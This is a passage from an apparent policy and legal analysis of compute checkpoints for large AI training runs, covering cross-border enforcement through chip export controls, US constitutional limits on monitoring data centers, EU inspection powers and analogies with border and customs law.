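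Enforcement would also need more people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This is a fair criticism of inspecting everything a company does, but checking a few large training runs against their declarations is a much smaller job, and six people with good records might manage it.

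### Enforcement across borders

A developer that cannot get chips in Virginia may try to rent them in a country without such a rule. For this reason, Heim and colleagues consider it essential that many countries adopt the requirement. Until that happens, a government could apply its rule to companies based in its territory, wherever they train. The United States could fine an American company for an undeclared training run in the Gulf, for example, but it would need the host country's help to inspect the data center. It would have even less power over a foreign company training there.

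Chips give exporting countries another form of leverage. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with a certified system of AI regulation could import advanced chips. Governments could similarly refuse to let domestic companies accumulate chips unless they accepted oversight. Belfield argues that the supply of chips is easier to control than that of nuclear equipment. Each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

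The threat of cutting off chip sales works slowly, because a country that loses access to new chips can still use the ones it has. The threat is weakest against China, the country that matters most, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips there and can't threaten to withhold what it already refuses to sell. Amodei wants to keep such restrictions while democracies slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Offering China chips as a reward for accepting inspections would work better.

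Belfield would assign inspections to an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency. The new agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. It could begin by checking whether companies had published the documents they promised, then test remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors into data centers. The IAEA also began with narrow rules, for research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to it.

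Critics of the IAEA analogy say that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is, that software is not a physical material like uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will produce evidence about the danger, that training depends on physical equipment even if the finished model does not, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. The second reply is convincing for large runs but much less so for small ones.

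The proposed agency would inspect companies and data centers. A rival proposal, the International AI Organization, would instead certify countries, as the Financial Action Task Force does for rules against money laundering. Certification would be cheaper and less intrusive, and it might be enough among allies. But it relies on each government to police its own companies, so it would do little to reassure the United States and China about each other.

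Neither body could impose serious penalties by itself. The IAEA can find a state in breach and withdraw its own assistance, but sanctions that bind every country come from the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto them. In a treaty between those two, the real penalty for a breach would be that the other side stopped complying.

Governments are still far from imposing such a requirement. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their November 2027 summit. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would cover human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for good. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* describes one of its principles as independent verification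 of development, which could eventually include training runs. None of the four points mentions compute, data centers or penalties. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The two most important governments, the United States and China, have shown little enthusiasm for international limits. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposed robust regulation. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

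### Power, competition and secrets

A checkpoint would let officials allow or block the most valuable projects of a few companies, and they could use that power to punish critics or favor friends. The events of June make this worry concrete. The government did not publish its order to Anthropic. S&P Global (2026) reports that other agencies did not review it beforehand, and that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the law required no such review.

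Supporters can reply that the government used this power without any checkpoint. A law with published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than export law does now, but only if it replaced their existing discretion. If they kept that discretion, the new law would give them a detailed record of every large run and a second way to stop it. Constitutional limits on searches and on restricting speech would also apply, but a court case could easily outlast a 90-day run.

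Cloud companies would also gain power. Google and Amazon could have to decide whether to pause a competitor's training. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could write safety conditions into their contracts and enforce them without waiting for a law, but this would give providers even more power over customers who are also rivals. A reasonable safeguard would be to let a provider pause a job for two or three days on its own authority and require a regulator's order for anything longer.

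Smaller providers may find the fixed costs of monitoring harder to bear than Amazon would. Heim and colleagues expect a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to providers that can host jobs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Whether they are right depends on the threshold. The registration threshold suggested earlier for runs of 10^26 operations is 16,000 H100s. A site with that many has about $640 million worth of chips, so its owner can afford a compliance department. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s, worth about $640,000, would cover universities and small cloud companies, and some of them would probably stop offering AI chips.

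Inspection can also leak secrets. Before the METR agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators might carry information to competitors. Safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once. METR's team at Anthropic already keeps its work from METR colleagues on other projects.

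Confidentiality rules reduce the risk of leaks, but they cannot determine what inspectors should do when a trade secret is also evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might be both a company's main advantage and the reason its model is unsafe. Secrets are easier to protect if inspectors check only the size, dates and declared purpose of a run, since the provider already knows most of this. The risk of leaks grows when inspectors rerun training, and it is greatest when they work for a rival state.

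The last objection is that using chips as leverage encourages other countries to make their own. No direct measurement of this effect is available, but the reaction to the June order provides some indirect evidence. Manthorpe reports in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that the loss of access to Fable caused a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. Their concern was access to models, but a threat to withhold chips could have a similar effect. Heim and colleagues add that foreign governments might become less willing to buy from American cloud companies under US oversight.

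Advanced chips are hard to copy, and a country that wanted its own supply would have to replace TSMC, ASML and the few makers of high-bandwidth memory. That could take many years, which gives exporters time to negotiate. Exporters would also provoke less resistance if they published the conditions for buying chips and applied them to their own companies too. A country that could count on getting chips by following the rules would have less reason to pay to develop worse chips of its own.

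## Search, privacy and speech limits on observing data centers

In the United States, an authority could probably require reports on how much compute a training run used and who paid for it, but it would have much more trouble getting access to the code, data or weights. This is mainly because of the Fourth and First Amendments to the Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches and usually requires officials to get a warrant from a judge first. The First Amendment protects free speech, including the freedom to stay silent.

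No American court appears to have ruled on compute monitoring, so any forecast depends on older cases about telephones, email, hotels and junkyards. The fullest analysis is *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology.

| What the authority wants to see | Likely result in US law | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute totals and customer identity | Lawful, if the company can contest a demand before it faces a penalty | Whether detailed power and chip readings count as ordinary business records |
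| The provider's opinion of a model's danger | Vulnerable under the First Amendment | How strict a test courts would apply |
| Code, data and weights | Officials would need consent, a warrant or a tightly limited inspection program | Whether AI training could become a "closely regulated" industry |

### Compute totals and customer identity

Courts generally hold that people give up Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily hand to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this third-party doctrine to the numbers a person dials, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Appeals courts have since treated internet addresses the same way. Lu expects courts to treat the compute a customer buys, its usage logs and its payment details similarly. A developer would therefore probably lose if it objected to the authority learning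 that it had rented 30,000 chips for 90 days.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to records of a cell phone's location, which reveal a person's movements in detail and which nobody really chooses to share. A developer might argue that second-by-second readings of its chips are similar. Its best support would be a 2018 case from Naperville, Illinois, in which a federal appeals court held that a city utility searched homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes. But the court found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't looking for crimes, and homes get more protection than businesses. A power meter at an observed data center, however, would take readings far more often, and its purpose would be to find violations. It's hard to predict how a court would rule on such readings, but collecting only monthly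 totals would be much safer legally.

A cloud company has rights in its own records, even where its customers have none. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, room, payment method and dates of stay, which is close to what a know-your-customer check collects. Hotels had to show this register to any police officer who asked, and an operator who refused risked six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the register, by five votes to four, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral person review the demand before they faced a penalty. The Court left the record-keeping duty in place. Google, which a checkpoint would cover, filed a brief supporting the hotels.

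A checkpoint law could easily meet this requirement. Officials could issue an administrative subpoena, a written demand for particular records that needs neither a judge's approval nor evidence of a violation. The company would then either hand over the records or ask a judge to cancel the demand. In 2002, the Justice Department counted about 335 such subpoena powers across the federal government. Routine reports may not even need a subpoena. In 1974, the Supreme Court rejected banks' challenge to a law that made them report large cash transactions. That ruling is probably the closest precedent for requiring companies to report large training runs.

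The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be a bigger obstacle here than the Constitution. It bars companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government, unless an exception applies, such as a subpoena or the customer's consent. This ban could block an agency from ordering cloud companies to report on their customers. Congress could remove this obstacle by writing an exception into the checkpoint law.

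A duty to report also compels speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the duty is justified and not too burdensome. Lu thinks a duty to report names, payment details and chip-hours would pass this test. The government must also show that the harm it wants to prevent is more than hypothetical. Lu finds ample evidence of foreign hackers misusing American cloud services, but a court might be more skeptical about the dangers of a model that nobody has trained yet.

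The foreign customers covered by the existing US rules have weaker constitutional claims than American developers would. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches by US agents of a nonresident foreigner's property abroad. It is less clear whether the amendment protects a foreign company's data on chips in Virginia. A rule covering American developers would face constitutional challenges that the existing rules have mostly avoided.

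### Judgments about a model's danger

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered only models that could help with malicious cyber activity. To comply, a cloud company might have had to decide what a model was for, which activities counted as malicious and whether the model could carry them out. Lu argues that these judgments are not purely factual, so courts would apply a stricter test than *Zauderer*. The strictest test, called strict scrutiny, requires a law to serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

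In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reached a similar conclusion about part of a California law. That part made social media companies report to the state on how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The court held that it was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A cloud company's view that a model could help somebody attack a power grid is also an opinion, though a less political one.

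A workload classifier's result falls somewhere between fact and inference. The provider can report the power readings, the network traffic and the classifier's score as facts, but concluding that a job is probably training is an inference. The safest rule would require the provider to report the numbers and leave the authority to interpret them. The drawback is that the numbers mostly show a run's size. Lu accepts that the scheme may be less useful to regulators if they receive less information, and describes a tradeoff between what is easy to measure and what best indicates risk.

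### Code, data and weights

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so a cloud company can search a customer's files without violating it unless the company is acting for the government. The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company is doing so, and the regional appeals courts use different ones. The Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. In the Sixth and Eighth Circuits, it is enough that the government compelled the search.

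Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but does not require them to look. Several appeals courts have therefore treated companies that scan for the images as private parties acting for their own business reasons. Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would have left cloud companies in the same position, because it required them to report only training runs they knew about.

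A checkpoint requires more because the provider has to monitor its customers. The largest providers do not appear to open customers' training data now. If a law ordered providers to do so, they could hardly claim to be acting for business reasons, and courts would probably treat them as government agents. That status would matter much less for billing records, because customers have little expectation of privacy in them, whoever examines them.

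The appeals courts also disagree about what officials can do after an automated alarm. The government may repeat a private company's search, but it may not go further without a warrant. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits held that officials went too far when they opened files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits allowed officials to open such files. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that Google's software was so reliable that opening the files revealed nothing new.

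The law could therefore differ between a data center in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which is in the Sixth. But a workload classifier would probably fail the Sixth Circuit's test too. Google's software matched files against known images, whereas about nine of every eleven alarms from the classifier in the earlier example were false. An official who opened a customer's training data because of such an alarm would learn much that the provider did not know.

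**Encryption.** Officials need a warrant only if the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that a developer that encrypts its data has one, just as a traveler who locks a briefcase does. The Supreme Court has strengthened this argument by protecting digital data more than ordinary containers. In *Riley v. California* (2014), for example, it required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Lower courts offer mixed support. One compared encrypted files to items in an opaque container. Another agreed that encryption helped create an expectation of privacy in a laptop but upheld the search under the third-party doctrine.

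The law professor Orin Kerr argued in a 2001 article that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy. According to Lu, Kerr reasoned in part that encrypting a message is like translating it into another language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected. Police who lawfully obtain a coded letter can try to decipher it. *Double Clicking on Fourth Amendment Protection*, a direct reply to Kerr, defends comparing encryption to a lock. Lu adds that Kerr wrote before the Supreme Court's main decisions on digital data.

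This dispute has limited importance for a checkpoint because Kerr's argument is about understanding data that the government already has. Officials would still need a lawful way to obtain it. In a later paper, summarized in the Cato Institute's *Virtual Fourth Amendment*, Kerr proposed requiring a warrant to collect the contents of protected internet communications. If courts treated stored training data the same way, officials would need a warrant to take an encrypted weight snapshot from a cloud company under either Kerr's or Lu's view. The two would disagree mainly about whether decrypting the snapshot was a further search.

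**Terms of service.** A customer might also consent to a search by accepting the provider's terms. In 2020, a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented this way, because the terms let Microsoft examine stored files to enforce its rules. But the Sixth Circuit held in 2010 that customers kept their expectation of privacy in email even though the provider had reserved the right to look at it. Lu doubts that accepting the current terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google amounts to consent, since those terms leave customers in control of their data and include nothing about monitoring it for the police.

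Providers could rewrite their terms of service. But if a law made them all use the same new wording, a developer could not choose a provider with different terms, and its agreement would not look very voluntary. Kerr thinks terms of service should be irrelevant to consent.

**Compelled decryption.** Some customers hold their own encryption keys, so the provider cannot read their data even if a court orders it to. The government might then demand that the provider build a way to access it. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would bypass the security of an attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, but the FBI got into the phone another way before a court could settle whether Apple had to comply (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*).

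Lu argues that ordering a cloud company to build a back door would compel speech. Courts have treated some encryption code as a way of expressing ideas, and building the back door would contradict the company's own privacy promises. The order would then face strict scrutiny. Lu expects it to fail that test because it would expose every customer's data to catch a few, who could add their own encryption.

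This is the weakest step in Lu's argument. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the best-known opinion calling code speech, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites several later cases in which courts upheld restrictions on software because of what it did. A 1994 federal law requires telephone companies to build networks that police can wiretap, and no court appears to have struck it down as compelled speech. But that law does not require companies to break encryption when only the customer has the key.

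A checkpoint could avoid the problem by asking the developer for the data instead of the cloud company, or by relying on privacy-preserving proofs. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that chips report only essentials, such as weight snapshots or whether a run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. But a snapshot contains the model, so reporting a hash of the snapshot would be safer.

### Warrants for inspecting a data center

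When a developer trains in its own data center, the authority has to inspect the building or demand the developer's records directly. The Supreme Court has allowed such inspections for decades, usually with a warrant that is much easier to get than one in a criminal case.

The main precedent is *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), which concerned housing inspections in San Francisco. The U.S. Supreme Court held that inspectors could get a warrant by showing that conditions in the area as a whole justified inspections, without having to suspect a particular home of violating the housing code. In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court extended the warrant requirement to businesses, after the owner of a locked warehouse refused to admit a fire inspector. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court accepted workplace safety inspection warrants based on general standards for choosing sites.

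A judge could therefore approve a plan to inspect every registered data center with more than 16,000 H100s once a quarter, even if there were no sign of wrongdoing at any particular one. The judge could also issue the warrant without telling the operator, so the inspection would still be a surprise.

Most companies would probably consent. Several frontier developers have supported outside checks, and Bernabei and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in a Senate hearing for an international agency to verify compute. A developer that refused a subpoena could ask for a hearing. In *Patel*, the Court suggested that an officer who feared tampering could guard the hotel register until the hearing. At a data center, the equivalent would be an order to preserve the logs and the latest weight snapshot. This would protect the evidence during a dispute, even one that lasted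 two weeks, or 16% of a 90-day run.

### Could AI training be a closely regulated industry?

Officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant. By 2015, the Supreme Court had recognized only four industries with so much government oversight that their owners could not expect much privacy: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

The search in *New York v. Burger* (1987) resembles a chip inspection. In 1982, New York police entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for the license and inventory that state law required. Burger had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from cars and parts, checked the numbers against a police computer and found that some of the cars and parts were stolen. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search, even though the law authorizing such inspections was only a few years old.

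*Burger* offers some support for adding AI training to the list of closely regulated industries. The Court repeated an earlier warning that it would be absurd to exclude a new industry with enormous potential dangers, such as nuclear power, just because its regulation was recent. The test is whether the rules are so thorough that an owner must expect regular inspections for specific purposes.

*Patel* makes it harder to apply the exception for closely regulated industries to AI training. The Court called the exception narrow and refused to apply it to hotels, which it did not consider intrinsically dangerous. It also said Los Angeles was wise not to argue that the disputed ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Congress might also be unable to bring AI training within the exception just by passing a law that allows warrantless inspections. American developers now face a few state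 laws and no general federal licensing system, so courts would almost certainly refuse to treat AI training as closely regulated today. They might accept the argument after some years of registration, licensing and regular inspections, especially if an accident had shown how dangerous the largest models could be.

Even then, a warrantless inspection program would have to pass three tests from *Burger*:

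1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry. Preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons would very likely qualify.
2. Warrantless inspections must be necessary. The authority could argue that an operator can replace a training job with inference in minutes. But Los Angeles also argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had warning, and the Court answered that police could get a warrant without giving any.
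3. The law must limit inspectors' discretion over the time, place and scope of a search. The Court has approved a program that inspected mines at least four times a year.

A checkpoint could do well on the third test because a computer could choose sites and training segments at random, which would make it much harder for inspectors to harass a company they disliked. In *Burger*, by contrast, the record did not show why the police had chosen to inspect that junkyard on that day.

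Making inspection a condition of registering may be easier. In *See*, the Court said it did not question licensing programs that require an inspection before a business operates, and would judge challenges to them case by case. A developer would know the terms before spending anything on training. The conditions would still have to be reasonable, so inspecting a declared run's records would be easier to defend than searching all the company's email.

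### Who can make the rule

An agency also needs a law that authorizes the checkpoint. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great economic or political importance. In 2024, it told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is important enough for the 2022 rule to apply, and they find no existing agency with the necessary power.

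The Biden administration based its reporting rules for AI developers on the Defense Production Act, a law that helps the government secure supplies for national defense. Nobody challenged the rules in court before President Trump revoked them. Mark and Scher think the act's power to collect information might support reports on large training runs, but they consider it a poor basis for restricting models. Executive Order 13984, which covers cloud customers and is still in force, relies on emergency powers over foreign threats, so it could not support a general rule for American developers. The government might therefore be able to require reports under existing law, but it would almost certainly need a new law to make developers wait for permission.

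Even with a new law, the agency could be too slow. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for the White House to review a draft rule, 30 to 180 days for public comments, and up to 90 more for review of the final version. That comes to 7 to 12 months, plus the time to write the rule and answer the comments. By then, a compute threshold could be badly out of date. Congress could set the first threshold itself and exempt later updates from some of these steps.

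### Licensing as a limit on speech

A developer might also argue that training a model is a form of speech, so the government cannot require permission first. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They doubt that it protects weights, which are instructions to a machine. The amendment probably also protects the text people produce with a finished model. Since the Supreme Court has not settled these questions, they advise legislators to assume that AI models have a high level of protection.

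That would not rule out licensing. Courts allow the government to license protected speech if the law has clear standards, the agency decides promptly, and the applicant can go to court, where the government has to justify a refusal. A licensing office that could block a run by never answering would fail this test, but requiring developers to notify the office and then wait for a set period would avoid the problem.

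Courts are more lenient when a rule regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, regardless of its content. There is a good argument that a compute checkpoint qualifies, because it applies to any run above a certain size and mainly controls where the run takes place. The argument would be weaker if officials could refuse a license because of what a model would learn. A court could well treat the rule in the earlier example, which forbade training on virology papers, as a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny.

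The government might still win. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to find the spread of biological weapons a more convincing danger than loss of control over AI, which may seem too speculative.

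Licensing raises a smaller problem of fair procedure. A developer that has spent $100 million on a half-finished run has more to lose from a suspension than one still applying for a license. Mark and Scher recommend that the law state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

### European inspection powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more direct access to a model's contents than any US law does. Under Articles 91 and 92, the European Commission can demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks, it can evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request.

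These powers apply to the company that provides the model, so they do not make a cloud company monitor its customers. The act, as passed in 2024, also did not let the Commission enter a data center to examine a general-purpose model. EU competition law does let Commission officials search company offices, and a European checkpoint would need a similar power of entry.

European rules for observing data centers would have to respect Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, the home and correspondence. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this article to business premises since the 1990s, though it gives governments more freedom there than in homes. In 2002, the court ruled against France for letting competition officials search companies without a judge's approval. In a 2014 case against the Czech Republic, it said that thorough court review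 after a search can make up for the lack of a warrant, but found that Czech law had not provided such review.

A 2013 case from Norway is the most relevant to data centers. Tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared, including material unrelated to taxes. The court accepted the demand because Norwegian law provided enough safeguards against abuse, such as letting the companies challenge it and keeping the copy sealed during the challenge. Inspectors at a European checkpoint could probably copy a developer's training records under similar safeguards, even from machines that held other customers' data.

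## How compute differs from people at a port of entry

Inspectors usually need consent or a warrant to enter an American data center, but a customs officer at an airport can open a traveler's suitcase without either, and without any reason for suspicion. If courts treated a registered data center as a port of entry, most of the constitutional limits on inspecting it would no longer apply. They probably won't, because the exception for border searches depends on something crossing a border, and most training runs don't. But the law on ports of entry also covers where people must arrive, how long officials can hold goods, and what they owe an importer in the meantime. Several of these rules would suit a compute checkpoint well, though applying them to compute is an inference, since Congress and the courts developed them for people and goods.

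### The duty to arrive at a designated place

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements for individuals* requires anyone who enters the United States on foot to use a crossing point the government has designated, report to an officer immediately, present whatever they are carrying, and stay until the officer lets them go. These rules cover citizens as well as foreigners. The penalty is $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and an intentional violation can also bring up to a year in prison. These penalties apply even if the person was carrying nothing illegal.

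A compute checkpoint would likewise penalize training in an unregistered building even if the model was harmless. The fines would have to be much larger, though, because at $2 an hour per chip, $5,000 pays for only five minutes of training on 30,000 chips.

Foreigners also commit a separate crime, under the U.S. Code's *Improper entry by alien*, if they enter at a time or place that officials have not designated, elude inspection, or get in through a deliberate lie or concealment. A first offense carries up to six months in prison and a later one up to two years. Santamaria (2023), in *Immigration Crimes*, traces the crime to 1929 and explains that it concerns how people enter, whether or not they would have qualified for admission. A compute law would need equivalents of all three offenses: training at an unregistered site, hiding a run at a registered one, and making a false declaration.

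U.S. arrival rules vary with the means of transport. Under the U.S. Code's *Report of arrival of vessels, vehicles, and aircraft*, cars and trucks can arrive only at designated crossing points. A ship's master reports after arriving, and regulations can allow up to 24 hours to do so. A compute checkpoint follows the rule for cars, since large training runs must go through registered data centers. The EU's AI Act is closer to the rule for ships because it gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission.

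Ports also differ in whom they can admit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Class A ports are for all foreigners and Class C ports are only for arriving ships' crews. An authority could similarly certify some data centers for any training run and others only for smaller runs or for developers with a good record.

### Separate rules for people and goods

Immigration officers inspect every foreigner who seeks admission. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspection by immigration officers; expedited removal of inadmissible arriving aliens*, they can require sworn answers about the purpose and length of a visit. If someone is not clearly entitled to enter, officers generally detain them until a hearing decides the matter. People who fear persecution can get an asylum interview, and if they fail it, an immigration judge must review the result within seven days if they ask.

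The U.S. Code's *Examination of merchandise* sets out a different process for goods. Customs keeps goods that require inspection until it has examined them, unless the importer posts a bond, a financial guarantee that it will obey the rules. Officers choose which packages to open. They have five working days to release or detain the goods, and another five to tell the importer why the goods were detained, how long the detention will probably last, what tests are planned and what information would speed things up.

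If Customs has not decided within 30 days, the law treats its silence as a refusal, so the importer can go to court. Customs must then show that it had good cause for the delay, or the court can order the goods released. These limits don't apply when another agency decides whether the goods can enter, which leaves a large gap.

The rules for goods are the better template for handling a paused training run. Thirty days would be too long, since leaving 30,000 H100s idle for even a week would cost nearly $6 million in lost value. But a compute law could copy the requirements for written reasons and a list of planned tests, and the agency's burden of proof, almost unchanged. The law should also bind whichever agency makes the decision.

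Customs law also distinguishes fraud from error. Officers who find an item that isn't on the invoice can seize the whole package if somebody left the item off to deceive them. Otherwise, they add its value to the bill. Similarly, a developer that hid a second training run inside a declared one might lose both models, while one that underestimated its utilization would correct the declaration.

### Why border searches need no warrant

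The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Ramsey* (1977). A customs inspector in New York noticed eight bulky envelopes from Thailand and weighed one, which was three to six times as heavy as a normal airmail letter. The inspector opened it without a warrant, found white powder and tested it for heroin. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that a country has the right to control who and what comes in, so a search at the border is reasonable simply because it takes place there.

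The Court relied on a July 1789 law that let customs officers search ships on suspicion but required a warrant for a house, store or other building. The Congress that passed it proposed the Fourth Amendment about two months later. Since a data center is a building, the 1789 law is a poor precedent for searching one without a warrant.

The Supreme Court also rejected the theory that the warrant exception for border searches is based on the risk that travelers might get away. An authority therefore couldn't claim the exception just by showing that an operator can hide a training job in minutes.

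*Ramsey* allowed customs officers to open letters, but regulations barred them from reading the letters without a warrant. The Court relied on that bar when it rejected a free speech objection, and it did not decide whether the searches would be lawful without it. Training data is largely text, so *Ramsey* would not settle whether officials could read it, even at a real border. Appeals courts also disagree about forensic searches of phones and laptops at the border. The Ninth Circuit requires reasonable suspicion, while the Eleventh does not.

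Objects get less protection from border searches than people do. In *United States v. Flores-Montano* (2004), officers at Otay Mesa, California, had a mechanic remove a car's fuel tank and found 37 kilograms of marijuana in it. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the officers had needed no suspicion to search the tank. The justices reasoned that the dignity and privacy interests that might limit an intrusive search of a person do not apply to a car. The work took about an hour, and a mechanic could put a tank back without damaging the car. The Court suggested that a destructive search might be different.

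The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Montoya de Hernandez* (1985) shows the contrast. Even at the border, the government had to justify a long detention of a person with evidence about that person. Officers at the Los Angeles airport detained a traveler from Bogotá who had swallowed 88 balloons of cocaine. According to Chan Robles' *Border Searches*, they held her for more than 24 hours without a warrant or contact with the outside world. The Court ruled that they could detain her because they reasonably suspected her of smuggling drugs inside her body, according to the Federalist Society's summary.

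### Checkpoints inside the country

In *Ramsey*, the Supreme Court noted that it had refused to extend border powers to stops in the interior. The Court has allowed some interior checkpoints on narrower grounds, and a compute checkpoint is legally closer to these than to the border.

*United States v. Martinez-Fuerte* (1976) concerned a permanent Border Patrol checkpoint on a freeway near San Clemente, California, 66 miles north of the Mexican border. The Court let agents stop cars for brief questions without suspecting anyone in them, but agents still needed consent or probable cause to search a car. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), the Court allowed a checkpoint for drunk drivers, where the average stop lasted 25 seconds. But in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down drug checkpoints because their main purpose was ordinary crime control.

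The Supreme Court's checkpoint rulings did not follow the success rates. The Court upheld the San Clemente checkpoint, where agents found deportable migrants in about one of every 850 cars, and the Michigan checkpoint, which led to two arrests among 126 cars. It struck down the Indianapolis checkpoints, where police made arrests in about 9% of their stops.

A compute checkpoint's purpose would therefore matter a great deal. Preventing dangerous models is a safety aim, like keeping drunk drivers off the road. But if prosecutors used the same meters to look for evidence of fraud or copyright infringement, the system would resemble the Indianapolis checkpoint. A law could reduce this risk by restricting how other agencies use the records.

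*Martinez-Fuerte* also suggests how much an official may do after an uncertain alarm. Over eight days at San Clemente, agents sent 820 cars aside for further questions and found deportable migrants in 171 of them, or 21%. The Court accepted further questions there but not searches. The workload classifier in the earlier example had a similar rate, with about two of every eleven alarms correct, or 18%.

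### No liberty or asylum claim

Stopping a training run does not detain anyone. An officer who wrongly turns a traveler away may be sending that person back to persecution, which is why immigration law provides asylum interviews, a protection that training runs don't need. A wrongly detained person also can't recover the lost days, while money can make up for most of what a developer loses when a run is wrongly paused. Officials can therefore justify pausing a run on weaker evidence than they should need to detain a person, which strengthens the case for compute checkpoints.

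The chips still have owners, and the people who use them have rights in their data and speech. These rights limit what an inspector can read more than they limit an inspector's ability to pause the chips briefly. Pausing an inference service by mistake could also hurt people, for example if a hospital relied on it.

The Supreme Court noted in *Flores-Montano* that drivers might be able to recover money if a search damaged their cars. A checkpoint law should go further and compensate developers for mistaken pauses. If the agency had to pay that compensation from its own budget, it would have a strong reason to check an alarm before acting on it.

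### One body, or many copies

A traveler turned away at Otay Mesa can't be crossing at San Ysidro at the same time, but a developer can save a copy of a model's weights and resume training elsewhere, or divide the work among several sites. Officers can also recognize a returning traveler by fingerprints, whereas a slightly altered copy of the weights no longer matches the original's hash. These differences weaken the case for a checkpoint that works alone. A checkpoint for compute also needs shared records and a way to track chips outside registered sites.

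Immigration law makes it a separate crime to return without permission after being removed from the country. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or up to 20 if the person had been convicted of certain serious crimes. A compute law could likewise prohibit resuming a refused run elsewhere. The prohibition should apply to the developer and anyone who knowingly helps, rather than to the model, because a model is so easy to alter.

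The authority also benefits because a run can be paused and resumed, just as a fuel tank can be removed and put back. The Court in *Flores-Montano* thought that delays of one or two hours were to be expected at the border. A two-hour pause would use less than 0.1% of a 90-day run and cost about $68,000 in lost chip value. The authority could therefore pause a run briefly a few times to inspect equipment without much loss, if the law allowed it.

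### A moment at the border, months in a data center

A border officer often has only a few minutes to decide, while an authority inspecting a training run has 90 days to question the developer again, compare the meter readings with the declaration and test early snapshots. The extra time makes inspection far more practical.

The length of a training run weakens the legal comparison with checkpoints. The Supreme Court approved interior checkpoints partly because the stops were so short, but inspecting a training run could take three months of continuous measurement instead of a 25-second conversation. Clearance at the start is also less reliable, because a developer can add forbidden data on day 60. The authority would need continuing powers over the run, which a port of entry doesn't normally have over goods it has released.

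### Many travelers, few sites

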